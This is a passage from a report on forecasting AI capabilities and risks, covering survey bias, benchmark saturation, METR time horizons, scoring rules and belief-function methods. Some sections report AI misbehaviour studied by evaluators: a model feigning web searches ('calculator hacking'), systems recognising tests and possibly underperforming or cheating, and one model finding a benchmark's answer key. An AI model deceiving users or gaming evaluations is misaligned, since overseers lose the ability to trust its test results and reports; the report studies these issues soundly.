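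The CDC's counts were imperfect because states reported some vaccinations late, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis with the counts raised and lowered by 5% and 10%. At an uptake of 60%, a 10% error is six percentage points, far less than the errors of the two large surveys.

The large surveys did worst because of how they found and weighted their respondents. Delphi-Facebook recruited active Facebook users and did not weight its answers by education or race. Adults with no more than a high-school education, who were less likely to be vaccinated, made up 21% of its weighted sample in March 2021, compared with 39% of the population. The Census Bureau could invite only the roughly 81% of households for which it had an email address or mobile number. Ipsos, by contrast, recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none.

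Education explains only a small part of the error. If we apply the vaccination rates that the Census survey found at each level of education to the Facebook survey's mix of respondents, the estimate rises by about three points. The Census survey weighted by education and was still 14 points too high. Presumably people who answered were more likely to be vaccinated than others with the same education. The surveys' wording may also matter, because Axios-Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine and let them answer that they had received it themselves.

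The errors also grew, from a few points in January to 17 and 14 points in May, so the large surveys got the trend wrong as well as the level. A constant bias in AI test results would not affect the estimated doubling time, but the surveys show that a bias can change over time.

In this report's terms, the surveys suffered from measurement bias. They tried to record a present fact and made no forecast. Their intervals assumed random sampling, and one could call the failure of that assumption a model error. But the mistake was in the input, so an epidemiologist who put the Facebook figure into a perfect model of the epidemic would still have got the wrong forecast.

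*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) provides a second comparison, between two surveys in India and the government's vaccination records for May to September 2021. Both surveys overestimated uptake, and the larger one, with a median sample of 25,000, was less accurate than the smaller one, with 2,700. Under Meng's formula, the larger sample size alone would have cut the error by a factor of about 2.6, so the larger survey's ρ must have been more than 2.6 times the smaller survey's.

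### How the IPCC widened its ranges

Shlyakhter's factor requires a record of past errors, which many forecasters lack. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) increased its stated uncertainty by judgement instead. Its 2013 Fifth Assessment Report used the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the climate models' projections. Read literally, this is a 90% range, but the panel called it "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. In the highest-emissions scenario, the range for 2081–2100 was 2.6 to 4.8°C of warming above the 1986–2005 average.

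The panel did this because the models did not cover all the uncertainty. They were the models that research groups happened to have built, and some shared components and could share mistakes. Most of the runs also took future greenhouse gas concentrations as given, which left out uncertainty about how much emitted carbon would stay in the air. Another reason was that the models' 90% range for how strongly the climate responds to rising carbon dioxide was close to the range the panel judged only "likely" after also considering observations.

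If the errors are normal, relabelling a 90% range as a 66% range multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.7, because a central 90% range extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the middle and a 66% range extends 0.95. The 90% range for the highest-emissions scenario would then be about 1.8 to 5.6°C. Since "likely" means at least 66%, the panel may have intended less widening.

This is a useful precedent for AI forecasters because the panel kept the models' range and changed the confidence attached to it, so readers could see both. But the size of the change was a judgement, expressed in one coarse category, and the projections for the end of the century can't yet be checked. Changing the confidence also doesn't shift the centre of the range, so it can't correct for models that all err in one direction. For 2016–2035 the panel also moved the range down, partly because some models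 had simulated faster warming than was observed.

Better models don't always narrow the range of projections. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* notes that assessments of future sea level have diverged in recent decades as models and physical understanding improved. Some of the earlier agreement must have arisen because the older models left out relevant processes.

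### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity that included shorter-term questions about AI. Some participants were superforecasters, people who had done very well in earlier tournaments, and others were experts in the subjects. By 2025, the institute could compare some of the forecasts with what had happened. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to AI doing at least as well as it did.

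| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions. The three benchmark scores still fell within the forecasters' central 90% ranges, since the forecasters had given more than a 5% chance to scores at least as high as each actual score. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, these probabilities would average about 50% over many independent questions. For the three benchmarks, they averaged 12% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts.

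These questions were not independent, however. General progress in language models raised all the scores together, so the table is closer to one large surprise than to four. It is good evidence that forecasters in 2022 underestimated how fast AI would improve, but weak evidence about how often their intervals fail in general, and it provides no direct evidence about forecasts of harm. Participants in the same tournament overestimated how fast some climate technologies would advance, so they weren't cautious about all technology.

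In a smaller test in February 2026, one forecaster predicted METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from their scores on other benchmarks. The forecaster put the benchmarks on a common scale of difficulty, then fitted METR's horizons to ability on that scale, using eight earlier AI systems. For Opus 4.6, the initial prediction was far above the 7.9 hours that the forecaster's Twitter followers expected. The forecaster lowered it to 8.7 hours, suspecting that Anthropic had published its most flattering scores.

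METR's estimate, after its March 2026 correction, is about 12 hours, nearly 40% higher than the prediction. At the doubling time of 89 days, that difference equals about six weeks of progress. But METR's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so we can't say whether the forecast or the measurement was closer to the truth. With only private tasks, METR's estimate is 7 hours 11 minutes, which makes the same prediction look too high. The forecaster also gave single numbers without ranges, so there is no stated uncertainty to check.

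Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark scores, and the forecaster added them to the fit. Opus 4.6's high estimate had come largely from its score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles that the forecaster's model had treated as the hardest benchmark. Gemini's very high score made that benchmark look easier, and GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although no one had retested either system. Error bars based on the noise in their scores would not have covered this change, which reflected model-form uncertainty because it came from the model's estimate of how hard the benchmarks were.

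Gemini's fitted horizon was 11 hours. The forecaster expected the real figure to be lower, because METR's horizon for Gemini's predecessor had been 18.5% below the fitted value. The same shortfall would give about nine hours.

### Which cases get remembered

Famous failures are a biased sample. People retell the story of Millikan's viscosity value because it was wrong, and they rarely write about error bars that held. The surprise index of 10% to 40% is better evidence than any single story because Henrion and Fischhoff examined series of measurements. Shlyakhter also used whole databases. But physicists may be more likely to remeasure a quantity when its current value looks doubtful, which would make past errors seem more common than they are.

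The vaccination study has a different selection problem. It was possible only because an official count existed, and most survey questions have none. Bradley and colleagues show how badly a survey of 250,000 people can fail, but three surveys can't show how often large surveys fail that badly. Delphi-Facebook had warned that its survey was meant for comparing places, times and groups, and that readers should treat its point estimates with caution. In March it was poor even at comparing states, since its ranking of them by uptake agreed only weakly with the CDC's (a rank correlation of 0.31). By May the correlation was 0.78, even though the overall error was larger. A badly biased measurement can therefore still be useful for comparisons.

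In other cases, including one in Shlyakhter's energy data, stated precision did track accuracy. The US government's 1987 projections for 1990 had narrower ranges than its 1983 projections and were somewhat more accurate. Relative to the stated ranges, the errors were about the same in both sets. Both sets of ranges were much too narrow, but a reader would have been right to trust the 1987 projections more.

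Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite evidence that meteorologists give well-calibrated forecasts of rain and, in the Pacific Northwest, of daily temperatures. They attribute this to practice on many similar events with quick feedback. Doctors' estimates of patients' chances of survival were also reasonably well calibrated, even though doctors don't routinely put numbers on them. Financial analysts, however, have significantly overestimated how fast companies' earnings would grow, even though they get regular feedback from published earnings.

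## Should forecasts widen most where measurements look most precise?

Stated precision was a fair guide to accuracy in some cases, but other precise measurements, such as the largest vaccination survey, were badly wrong. Those failures might suggest that forecasts should widen most where measurements look most precise. This claim has two readings, one that follows from simple arithmetic and one that requires a condition only some AI evaluations are likely to meet.

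### Two readings

Suppose a measurement has a standard error s, and the model that turns it into a forecast adds an independent error with standard deviation b, in the same units. The total error then has standard deviation √(s² + b²). The table uses b = 0.5, and its last column shows how often a 95% interval based on s alone would contain the outcome, assuming normal errors.

| Measurement error s | Total error | Total divided by s | Coverage of an interval based on s alone |
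|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 5.1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 83% |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 92% |

The weaker reading asks how much the stated interval must be corrected. The most precise measurement needs an interval about five times as wide as the stated one, while the least precise needs one only 12% wider. More precise measurements need proportionally larger corrections whenever b is the same for all the measurements.

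The stronger reading is that the most precise inputs should have the widest forecasts. The table contradicts this, because the total error is still smallest in the first row. For the stronger reading to hold, b has to rise as s falls. If input 1 is more precise than input 2, its forecast should be wider only if

b₁² − b₂² > s₂² − s₁²

If b changes smoothly with s, the forecast widens as s falls whenever −db/ds > s/b. When s falls from 1 to 0.1, b has to rise from 0.5 to over 1.11 before the forecast gets wider. When s falls from 0.2 to 0.1, b only has to rise from 0.5 to 0.53. The condition is therefore hard to meet between a rough measurement and a precise one, but easy to meet between two precise ones.

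### Why a precise AI test can have a large error

Some of the things that make a benchmark score precise, such as saturation, could also make it a worse guide to the real world. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the leading AI systems and their scores are near its apparent ceiling. The standard error of a score shrinks as the score approaches 100%. With 400 independent tasks, it falls from 2.4 points at a score of 60% to 0.7 points at 98%.

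However, this precision depends on whether the error is measured in percentage points or relative to the failure rate. Two standard errors either side of a 98% score give a failure rate of 0.6% to 3.4%, nearly a sixfold range. At a score of 60%, the same calculation gives 35% to 45%. If the forecast depends on how often the system fails, the 98% score is the less precise input.

Akhtar and colleagues compared the best and fifth-best scores on 60 benchmarks. On 29 of them, the gap was less than about 0.6 of its standard error, calculated as if a benchmark with n tasks had only √n. Benchmarks with documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or test items that appeared in training data, were more often saturated. But they were also older (51.5 months on average, compared with 30.9), so the researchers could not tell whether the problems caused the saturation. Benchmarks with more tasks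 were less saturated. This is only weak evidence against a link between precision and poor quality, because a larger test set reduces the standard error in their index, which automatically lowers the measured saturation.

Training on test items supports the stronger reading more clearly. Suppose a system can solve 60% of unseen tasks but has memorised the answers to half of a 400-task test. Its score rises to 80%, and the standard error falls from 2.4 points to 2.0. The bias rises from zero to 20 points, so the condition is easily met. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, may be a real case. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that scores on it increasingly reflected exposure to the relevant code during training. OpenAI also found that some tests rejected correct solutions, which would lower scores.

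Automatic grading lets evaluators run many trials. Jackson and colleagues note that most evaluations are designed for reproducibility and comparison under simplified conditions, while risk models need inputs that reflect adaptive attackers and varied targets. This mismatch grows only if evaluators replace realistic tasks with ones that a program can grade, not if they run more trials of the same task. For example, at a 50% success rate, 25 realistic trials have a standard error of 10 percentage points, and 2,500 automatically graded puzzles have a standard error of 1 point. If the realistic trials are unbiased, the puzzles give a worse forecast once their model error exceeds about 10 points.

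*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is a rare comparison of predicted and actual model behaviour. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last reply with one from an unreleased OpenAI model, and used the rate of misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast the model's rate after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

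The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Sampling noise can't explain the gap. Even if the forecast had come from only 100,000 conversations, a count of two would have a 95% upper limit of about seven.

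To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations in the simulated environment and compared the results with real use. They estimate that without differences between the two environments, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is good evidence that a large sample can have a large model error, but it doesn't show that the model error grows with the sample.

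### AI systems that recognise a test

A system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a system never misbehaves when it recognises a test, recognises 99% of tests, and misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has about an 82% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. The usual 95% upper limit on the misbehaviour rate would then be about 0.3%, although the rate in ordinary use is close to 2%. The result is precise partly because the system behaves uniformly when tested.

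AI systems can often recognise tests when asked. In July 2026, Williams and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to drive most of these judgements. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI systems to classify 746 transcripts. Across random pairs of one test and one real transcript, the systems rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, counting ties as half. Each company's newest system did better than its older ones. Li and colleagues measured whether systems recognise tests when prompted, but not whether they act on that recognition.

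The evidence that AI systems behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which altering a system's awareness of being tested changed its safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between systems. It also cites a 2026 study in which inserting or removing explicit statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight systems (those with public parameters) had at most small effects on their answers.

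Measuring awareness is difficult too. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six open-weight systems. But at least 93.9% of each system's responses showed no stated awareness, and the internal signal predicted such statements poorly. Evaluators who look only for explicit statements could therefore miss many cases. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of one leading system because the system so often said it was being tested.

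Even the direction of the error can vary. A system might behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. On capability tests it might deliberately underperform or cheat. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, and found the answer key.

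### When the results agree too well

Very consistent results can be a sign that something is wrong. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that when there is even a small chance of a systemic failure, more unanimous evidence can reduce confidence in a conclusion.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a safeguard is equally likely to work or not. Each check gives the right answer 90% of the time, independently, but there is a 1% chance that the checking program is broken and always reports success. After three successes in a row, the probability that the safeguard works is about 98.5%. It falls to 93% after 20 and to about 60% after 50. A working program with a 10% error rate would very rarely report 50 successes in a row, so a long run becomes evidence that the program is broken.

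This supports the stronger reading, but only when the evaluator knows how much the results should vary. AI systems often pass every attempt at a task or fail every attempt, so ten identical results on one task are normal. Identical results from many graders who usually disagree would be more suspicious.

### Distance from the data

In METR's time horizon estimates, model error is larger where measurements are less precise. The suite has too few long tasks, so the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a very wide interval and was the most sensitive to the choice of curve. A forecaster who widened forecasts most where measurements look most precise would widen those for weaker systems, whose horizons METR could measure more precisely, and leave the one for Opus 4.6 relatively narrow.

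The weaker reading still holds. The interval for Opus 4.6 is already wide, and adding the uncertainty from the choice of curve would widen it by only about 4%.

Distance from the data is usually a better guide to model error than precision. Suppose a forecaster using Kennedy and O'Hagan's model knows its parameters and has observed the discrepancy exactly at one point. At a distance d from that point, the standard deviation of the discrepancy is

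b(d) = σ√(1 − exp(−2λd²))

With σ = 0.5 and λ = 1, b(d) is zero at the observation, 0.31 at a distance of 0.5, 0.46 at 1 and almost 0.5 at 2. Repeating the measurement at the original point can't reduce b(d) any further.

OpenAI's study gives some direct evidence for using distance. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent conversations from OpenAI's own service. The older data gave worse forecasts even with large samples of 100,000 conversations for each of three models.

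But distance can be hard to measure. The gap between a puzzle and a real network has no obvious scale, unlike temperature or release date. A forecaster can also measure the wrong distance. In the case of the 21-fold error, the conversations were recent, but most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. And distance can't predict every error, since physicists have badly misjudged constants without extrapolating. Forecasters should therefore consider every difference between the test and the situation of interest that could matter, and widen the forecast more where those differences are larger.

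### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very small probabilities need a different correction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

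In one example, a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, and almost all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The same thing could happen with an argument that an AI system is safe. The table uses an invented 5% chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is.

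| Probability given by the argument | Overall probability | Overall divided by original |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.55% | 0.96 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.145% | 1.45 |
| 0.001% | 0.051% | 51 |
| 0.0001% | 0.050% | 501 |

Once the argument's estimate is below about 0.01%, lowering it further hardly changes the result, because the second term alone is 0.05%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. A physicist who had analysed its safety spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the analysis is so much larger that the exact figure is almost irrelevant.

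Ord and colleagues use several kinds of evidence to estimate how often arguments fail. One study they cite estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. They also discuss an assessment of an earlier accelerator that put the risk of a disaster involving "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. Even if each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%.

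The main objection is that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. In the one-in-a-billion example, if that probability were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the original estimate would stand. A flawed safety argument doesn't make disaster likely, because other reasons to expect safety may remain. Later researchers found a real flaw in the accelerator argument, which didn't account for the fact that people could only have observed a world where Earth had survived. After correcting it, they put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

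Ord and colleagues accept that this term is very hard to estimate, but they argue that a very low value needs its own justification and that nearly any plausible value is higher than one in a billion. That is persuasive, but it means the formula mostly shows where more argument is needed. One remedy is to find a second argument for safety that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Shared assumptions would make that chance higher.

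*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that people's claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny, so the extreme form of the problem doesn't apply to most of them. The formula can still matter if the model is very doubtful. Suppose a model gives a risk of 1.6%, but there is a 30% chance that the model is badly wrong and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then about 4.1%. If the model's estimate were very high, the same correction would lower it.

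### Objections to widening

Widening a forecast can count the same error twice. METR's published intervals, for example, already allow for the choice of tasks and contain most of the alternative estimates. They may not include every model error, but a forecaster should check what they cover before adding more. Suppose a forecaster widens a standard error from 0.1 to 0.51 because similar measurements have often been wrong in the past. If the forecaster then adds a model error of 0.5 for the same failures, the total rises to 0.71, which is 40% too wide.

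Very wide intervals can also be useless. A forecast that an attack's success rate lies between 1% and 99% will almost always be right, but it won't help anyone choose between defences. This is a good reason not to widen every forecast by a large standard factor, but it doesn't justify reporting a narrow interval when the evidence supports only a wide one. If a decision requires a narrower forecast, it also requires more evidence to reduce the model error.

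A related objection is that proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, penalise vague forecasts. Two common rules are the log score, which stacking uses, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. Both penalise intervals that are too wide or too narrow, but by different amounts.

If a forecast is normal and correctly centred, with standard deviation σ, and the actual errors have standard deviation τ, the expected extra loss under the log score is

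ln(σ/τ) + τ²/(2σ²) − ½

The table compares this with the percentage increase in the expected CRPS loss.

| Stated standard deviation, relative to the true one | Extra log-score loss | Increase in CRPS loss |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 10.4 | 24% |
| Half | 0.81 | 8% |
| Equal | 0 | 0% |
| Double | 0.32 | 16% |
| Five times | 1.13 | 121% |

The log score penalizes an interval that is too narrow more than one that is too wide by the same factor, while the CRPS does the opposite. Scoring rules therefore give no general reason to prefer narrow or wide forecasts. A forecaster who is unsure how large the model error is should report a mixture of the possibilities, which gives the best expected score under either rule.

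The calculator-hacking forecast shows how much the log score can penalise a rate stated without uncertainty. If a test on 100,000 conversations found 35 cases, a forecast that treated the rate as exactly 1.7 per 100,000 would have a log-score loss of about 75. Allowing the rate to vary by a factor of about 2.7 either way (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) would reduce the loss to about 9. If the central estimate had been right, the same allowance would have increased the loss by only about 2.

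Williams and colleagues used the log score for their main comparisons, with no allowance for error in the predicted rates. Their simulation beat a forecast of no change from the previous model in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better where rates changed more, with the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

The strongest objection to widening applies when the forecaster knows the direction of the bias. Suppose s is 0.1 and the model's error has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A forecaster who leaves the centre alone must allow for a total error of √(0.1² + 0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.51. Subtracting the expected 0.4 centres the forecast better and lowers the total error to 0.32.

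Time horizons are a good candidate for shifting the centre of a forecast, not just widening its interval. METR's correction for errors in task lengths lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 but raised its 80% horizon by 9%. Widening both intervals symmetrically would not have captured these opposite changes. The correction is itself very uncertain, so a forecaster who shifts the centre should still allow for error in the size of the shift. Where even the direction is unclear, as with systems that recognise tests, widening is the better choice because there is no good basis for a shift.

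## Reporting the two uncertainties and deciding with them

A forecaster who has widened or shifted an estimate still has to tell the people who must act on it how uncertain it is. AI developers have often left out even the noise in their test scores, which is the easier of the two uncertainties to report.

### What developers report now

*Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), a post by an economist, criticizes AI companies for usually publishing a single score for each evaluation without an interval, even when they are testing for rare and catastrophic risks. The economist asked Gelman, a Bayesian statistician, why they do this. Gelman replied that he didn't know the field well enough to say, but imagined some evaluations do report uncertainty. His general advice was to rerun a model from different starting points, which gives an approximate lower bound on one source of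 uncertainty. Anything more requires a model of the data collection, either explicit, as in a Bayesian analysis, or implicit, as in resampling.

Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, answered that there was no deep reason. He blamed bad convention, laziness and the difficulty of writing for a worldwide audience, and said that OpenAI does measure error bars internally. He added that even the sample size can be ambiguous, giving the example of a test with 150 questions in three topics, ten answers per question and one trained model. Counting all 1,500 answers as independent would usually make the interval too narrow, as with repeated runs of an agent task. An interval from a single trained model also doesn't cover how much the score would change if the company trained the model again. Given this ambiguity, it is better to report an interval and explain how it was calculated than to leave it out.

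Some machine-learning researchers doubt that error bars deserve much attention. *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) quotes a description of the push for fuller reporting as "a weird obsession with statistics". The complaint is partly justified where model error is much larger than noise, because readers may take the error bar for the whole uncertainty. The usual formula can also misstate the noise itself. Bowyer and colleagues' 2025 paper *Position* found that it generally makes error bars far too small on small benchmarks. For example, a system that passes all 40 tasks in a test gets a standard error of zero, although a failure rate of up to about 7% is consistent with that result.

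Recent system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, describe the largest risks mostly in words. Anthropic's executive summary in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to a separate risk report. Anthropic also judges that the model falls short of its CB-2 threshold for helping people develop novel chemical or biological weapons, because the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human expertise. The summary gives no probability or range for either judgement. Anthropic does mention sampling error for a less serious risk, calling a small drop in election-integrity results "within the margin of error".

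The CB-2 judgement depends on the causal claim that a weapons programme would need the expertise the model lacks. An interval around a test score would not cover the chance that this claim is wrong. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had reached the same CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It had also rated alignment risk "low rather than very low" because its uncertainty had increased. Letting uncertainty raise the rating is sensible, but readers can't tell from the rating alone whether more tests or a better argument would lower it.

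### Six levels of treating uncertainty

Other fields have a scale for how fully an analyst treats uncertainty. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) describes its six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The table applies them to the invented hacking example with its two model forms, halving and five-step. It assumes that attackers make ten independent attempts a year with the system and that each success costs $10 million.

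| Level | What the analyst provides | In the hacking example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard and how it could cause harm | The system can break into networks |
| 1 | The worst case | All ten attempts succeed, costing $100 million |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | $60 million, which losses exceed about 1% of the time under halving |
| 3 | A best estimate | About $19 million a year, averaged over both forms |
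| 4 | One risk curve | A 33% chance of losing at least $30 million |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | A 62% chance of that loss under halving, 4% under five-step |

A risk curve gives, for each possible loss, the probability of losing at least that much. At level 4, the analyst averages over everything uncertain and draws a single curve, which mixes randomness with lack of knowledge. At level 5, the analyst draws a curve for each set of assumptions. Each curve shows the randomness that remains under those assumptions, and the spread between curves shows the lack of knowledge.

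A verbal rating such as "low" is closest to level 3. SaferAI's cyber models go further by giving a whole distribution for the expected loss, but every draw uses the same equation. The higher levels take more work, and Paté-Cornell discusses when a full analysis is worthwhile. For example, level 1 is enough if the worst case is tolerable.

### A family of curves for an AI system

The top level of a report on the hacking system would look like the next table. The bracketed ranges come from noise in the test score, which could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 65%.

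| Loss in one year | Halving | Five-step | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $10 million | 97% (96–98%) | 55% (41–71%) | 76% |
| At least $30 million | 62% (55–68%) | 4% (1–10%) | 33% |
| At least $50 million | 15% (11–20%) | 0.05% (0.01–0.3%) | 8% |

More test runs would shrink the measurement uncertainty, shown in brackets, but not the model-form uncertainty, shown by the differences between the middle columns. A real report would need more than two model forms and reasons for their weights.

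The last column is enough for a decision about a single year's expected losses, but it can mislead over longer periods. Consider a company that can survive one year with a $30 million loss but not two in a row. Whichever form is right in the first year is also right in the second, so the company should square the 62% and the 4% separately and then average the results, which gives a 19% chance of two such years. Squaring the 33% instead would give 11%.

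### The case against a single probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) objects to asking experts for a single probability of AI catastrophe. He argues that probability works well for randomness but poorly for ignorance, which dominates questions about AI catastrophe.

His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as 1/6, if none of the unseen sides has one, or as high as 4/6, if all three do. Lohn calls the lower number Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the higher one Plausibility, what is left after removing the evidence against it. Both terms come from the theory of belief functions, also called Dempster-Shafer theory. An expert's view becomes three numbers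 that add up to one:

C (certainty that it will happen) + N (certainty that it won't) + I (ignorance) = 1

Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. Lohn converts these to a probability with C/(C + N), which gives 1/3, the share of stars among the sides already seen.

Very different views can produce the same probability. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] and one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would both answer 25%, but the first claims to know all that matters and the second almost nothing. Similar views can also produce very different probabilities. In one study, a group worried about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they see against extinction. He doesn't think this happened, since the groups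 also gave different arguments for and against, but the probabilities alone can't rule it out. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

Combining experts is harder. Dempster's rule multiplies the numbers of two independent experts, discards the combinations in which they contradict each other, and rescales the rest:

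C = (C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂)/(1 − K), where K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

K measures the conflict between the sources being combined. Yager's rule adds K to ignorance instead of dividing by 1 − K, as Dempster's rule does. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and the other is 20% certain.

| What the experts mean by the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
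| "I'm certain it won't happen" | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| "I'm certain it won't happen" | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The same two percentages give a Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on the answers to a question that surveys rarely include. This is a strong argument for including the question, but less of an argument for using the combination rules, because the choice of rule alone moves Plausibility from 4% to 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this difference is an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, he suggests a method closer to averaging.

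### Probability boxes

Another alternative Lohn mentions, the probability box, needs no weights on the model forms. The analyst gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability that a quantity X is at most x, for every value of x:

F_low(x) ≤ P(X ≤ x) ≤ F_high(x)

The risk curves above form a simple probability box. If the success rate could be anything from the bottom of the five-step range to the top of the halving range, the chance of losing at least $30 million lies between 1% and 68%. The box doesn't show which values in that range are more likely. It also covers only the models used to build it, so if both model forms omit the same factor, the true probability could be above 68%.

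### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would answer that a company must either buy a defence or not buy it, and an interval often doesn't say which. Suppose a defence halves the success rate of attacks for a year. It would save an expected $15 million under the halving form and $3.9 million under the five-step form. If it costs $3 million, it is worth buying under both, and nobody needs to weigh the forms. At $6 million the forms disagree. The defence then pays for itself if the weight on halving is above

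(6 − 3.9)/(15 − 3.9) = 19%

A company that buys it to save money is acting as if the weight is above 19%, whether or not it states one. Planning for the worst case also implies a weight. At $14 million, a company that always assumed the higher risk would still buy, which amounts to putting nearly all the weight on halving.

Judging each decision separately by its worst case can also mean passing up a certain profit. For example, someone might offer two bets on Lohn's die for 40 cents each. One pays a dollar if a star comes up, and the other pays a dollar if it doesn't. The first has a worst-case value of 17 cents and the second 33 cents, so a person who considers them separately refuses both. Buying both costs 80 cents and is certain to pay a dollar.

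But the Bayesian's probability depends on an assumption about what hasn't been seen. Lohn's formula gives 1/3 for the star, so the first bet looks bad at 40 cents. Giving each unseen side an even chance of a star raises the probability to 5/12, about 42%, which makes the same bet look good. For the expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], splitting the ignorance evenly gives about 50%, while Lohn's formula gives 25%. When ignorance is that large, the probability comes almost entirely from the prior, and readers can't tell this from the probability alone.

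Lohn's main aim is to communicate risk better, and he leaves open whether Belief and Plausibility are more accurate than probability. Even Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of belief functions, grants that they "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because an interval shows whether the evidence alone settles a decision, and weights are needed only when it doesn't. Reporting the break-even weight of 19% is useful under both approaches, because readers who would never agree on an exact weight may still agree that it is above 19%.

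### What a study is worth

Keeping the two uncertainties separate also shows which research to fund. In the hacking example, more test runs would barely reduce the total uncertainty. Ten realistic attempts with three successes, however, would move the weights to about 90/10 in favour of halving and cut the standard deviation from about 0.11 to 0.07.

However, nobody can guarantee in advance that a study will end at 90/10. One success in the ten attempts would leave the weights at 24/76, and two would leave them at 62/38. The chance of getting one or two successes is about 44%. Averaged over all possible results, the ten attempts would cut the variance by about half.

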